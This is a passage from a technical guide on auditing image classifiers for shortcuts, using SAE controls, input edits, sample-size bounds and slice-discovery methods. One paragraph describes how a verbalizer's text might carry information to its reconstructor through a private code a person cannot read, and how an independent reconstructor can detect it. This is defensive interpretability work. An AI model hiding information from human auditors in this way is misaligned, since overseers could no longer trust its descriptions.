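With the SAE's reconstruction, overall accuracy falls by only two points, but the network does better where the background is misleading and worse where it is helpful. One would expect this pattern if the SAE had dropped a shortcut, so the small overall drop is not good evidence that the SAE kept nearly everything important. An auditor who studied only the latents would expect about 85% accuracy on unusual backgrounds, but the real network would get 60%.

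Any disturbance might have had a similar effect, so the auditor needs a control. They replace each residual with a random error of the same length. They make these errors from differences between real activations, because errors in completely random directions can be too mild. With these errors, accuracy is 94% on usual backgrounds and 58% on unusual ones, so the improvement depends on what the SAE removed. This control matters even more when a network is usually wrong about a group. If accuracy on unusual backgrounds had been 20%, noise alone could have raised it towards 50%, and the auditor might have thought the SAE had removed a shortcut.

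The residual contains more than the background, so the auditor isolates the background part. They use the pictures with independent birds and backgrounds to find the average difference between activations for water and for land, then add only the part of the residual along that direction back to the reconstruction. Accuracy on unusual backgrounds falls from 85% to 63%, close to the original 60%. Adding an equally long part of the residual along a random direction leaves it at 84%. The background information in the residual is therefore enough to bring back most of the mistakes.

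Every intervention so far has given the later layers an artificial activation, so the auditor's last check leaves the network unmodified and changes the pictures instead. Moving a bird from its usual background to an unusual one changes 36% of the network's answers. Moving it to another background of the same kind changes only 3%, so the edges left by cutting out the bird can't explain most of the effect.

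The auditor can now report a shortcut that the network uses and the SAE mostly omits. Training the SAE on more pictures with unusual backgrounds might improve the summary, but the network would still make the same mistakes until someone corrected it. After changing either the SAE or the network, the auditor should repeat the tests on new pictures.

### Text descriptions and sample size

Suppose the auditor also has an NLA for this layer, and none of its descriptions of the 300 unusual pictures mentions the background. (These numbers are invented too.) If a proportion $p$ of such descriptions would mention it, the chance of seeing none in 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest proportion that the result leaves plausible:

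$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01$$

So up to about 1% of such descriptions could still mention the background. In general, if a check of $n$ descriptions finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 descriptions with no cases.

The same reasoning applies to a search for a rare cue, such as a photographer's signature. If the auditor finds no signatures in 300 random pictures, a collection of a million could still contain 10,000, or 1%. An auditor who notices only half the signatures has to double that limit to about 2%.

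The sample also has to come from the right group. A random sample of 300 test pictures would include only about 30 with unusual backgrounds, and finding no cases among those 30 would still allow a rate of up to 10% in that group. The formula assumes the sampled items are independent. For a language model, 300 tokens from one conversation are much weaker evidence than one token from each of 300 conversations.

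Even if no description mentions the background, the text might convey it through a private code between the verbalizer and its reconstructor. The auditor can check by giving the same text to a reconstructor that never trained with this verbalizer, then running a background probe on both reconstructions. If the AUC is 0.80 with the original reconstructor and 0.52 with the independent one, the text probably contains a code that a person couldn't read. If both AUCs are high, ordinary words in the text may reveal the background indirectly, and the auditor should look for them. If both are close to 0.50, the description has most likely left the background out. Reversing single claims wouldn't distinguish these cases, because that test misses low-variance signals.

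### When nobody can name the shortcut

The audit in the worked example became much easier once the auditor thought of backgrounds. An auditor with no such idea can look for groups of similar mistakes. *CB-SLICE* (2026) does this for concept bottleneck models and describes each group with keywords drawn from the concepts.

Similar mistakes can come from a shortcut, a group that is too rare in the training data, or wrong labels. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) tests its method on planted faults of all three kinds. In the shortcut case, a chest X-ray classifier learned to associate medical devices with the absence of a collapsed lung. An auditor should check the labels first, then change the suspected cue in some pictures. If the network's answers don't change, it may have seen too few examples of that group.

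Searching for mistakes also requires enough pictures in which the shortcut fails. In most of the datasets that Delzer and Bender built, the validation set, the data used to choose between versions of a network, had only two pictures from each of the rarest groups. Measured accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that gets 60% of such pictures right would have a 36% chance of getting both right and appearing perfect.

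Software can also suggest names for the auditor to consider. *S²COPE* generated descriptions such as "orange circular marker" for the calibration patches in skin images, without prior information about them. Filtering by these concepts found 83.4% of the pictures with artefacts, and 95.5% of the pictures it removed contained one. The discovery wasn't completely independent, because the researchers used labels for the patches to decide which groups of concepts to filter.

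*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) needs no such labels. It splits activations into concept vectors, uses gradients to look for suspicious ones, and suppresses them while the network runs to see whether its behaviour improves. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only the probabilities a classifier outputs. It describes individual pictures as well as whole classes and counts recurring terms, because a class description can omit a cue that affects only a few pictures. Using these descriptions to correct a Waterbirds classifier gave 88.6% accuracy on the worst group. But Waterbirds is a famous example of a background shortcut, so this result is weaker evidence about shortcuts that nobody has seen before.

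Each method of searching for shortcuts can miss some of them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains that methods based on a network's performance often assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real task and that some examples lack it. Methods that alter the input usually need someone to choose the alterations. One exception automatically removes bands of spatial frequency from pictures, which can reveal reliance on fine texture or broad patches of colour without anyone specifying either in advance. For cues that overlap in a picture, such as a texture and a colour cast, Delzer and Bender suggest clustering heatmaps from deeper layers, where the network may have separated the cues.

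An expert can sometimes expose a shortcut without identifying it. The method that Delzer and Bender tested alters a picture so that the network's answer flips, and the expert only has to say whether the correct answer changed too. The share of cases in which the expert agrees with the network is the *feedback accuracy*. If the expert agrees about 30 of 100 altered pictures, the other 70 show changes that flipped the network's answer but shouldn't have, and the auditor can look for what those changes have in common.

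This can work even if the shortcut matches the label in every available picture, because altering the pictures creates counterexamples. In that case, the network would look perfect on an ordinary test set, and a search for mistakes would find nothing. An auditor who can't generate altered pictures has to collect new ones from a place where the correlation is likely to break, such as a clinic that doesn't mark moles before photographing them.
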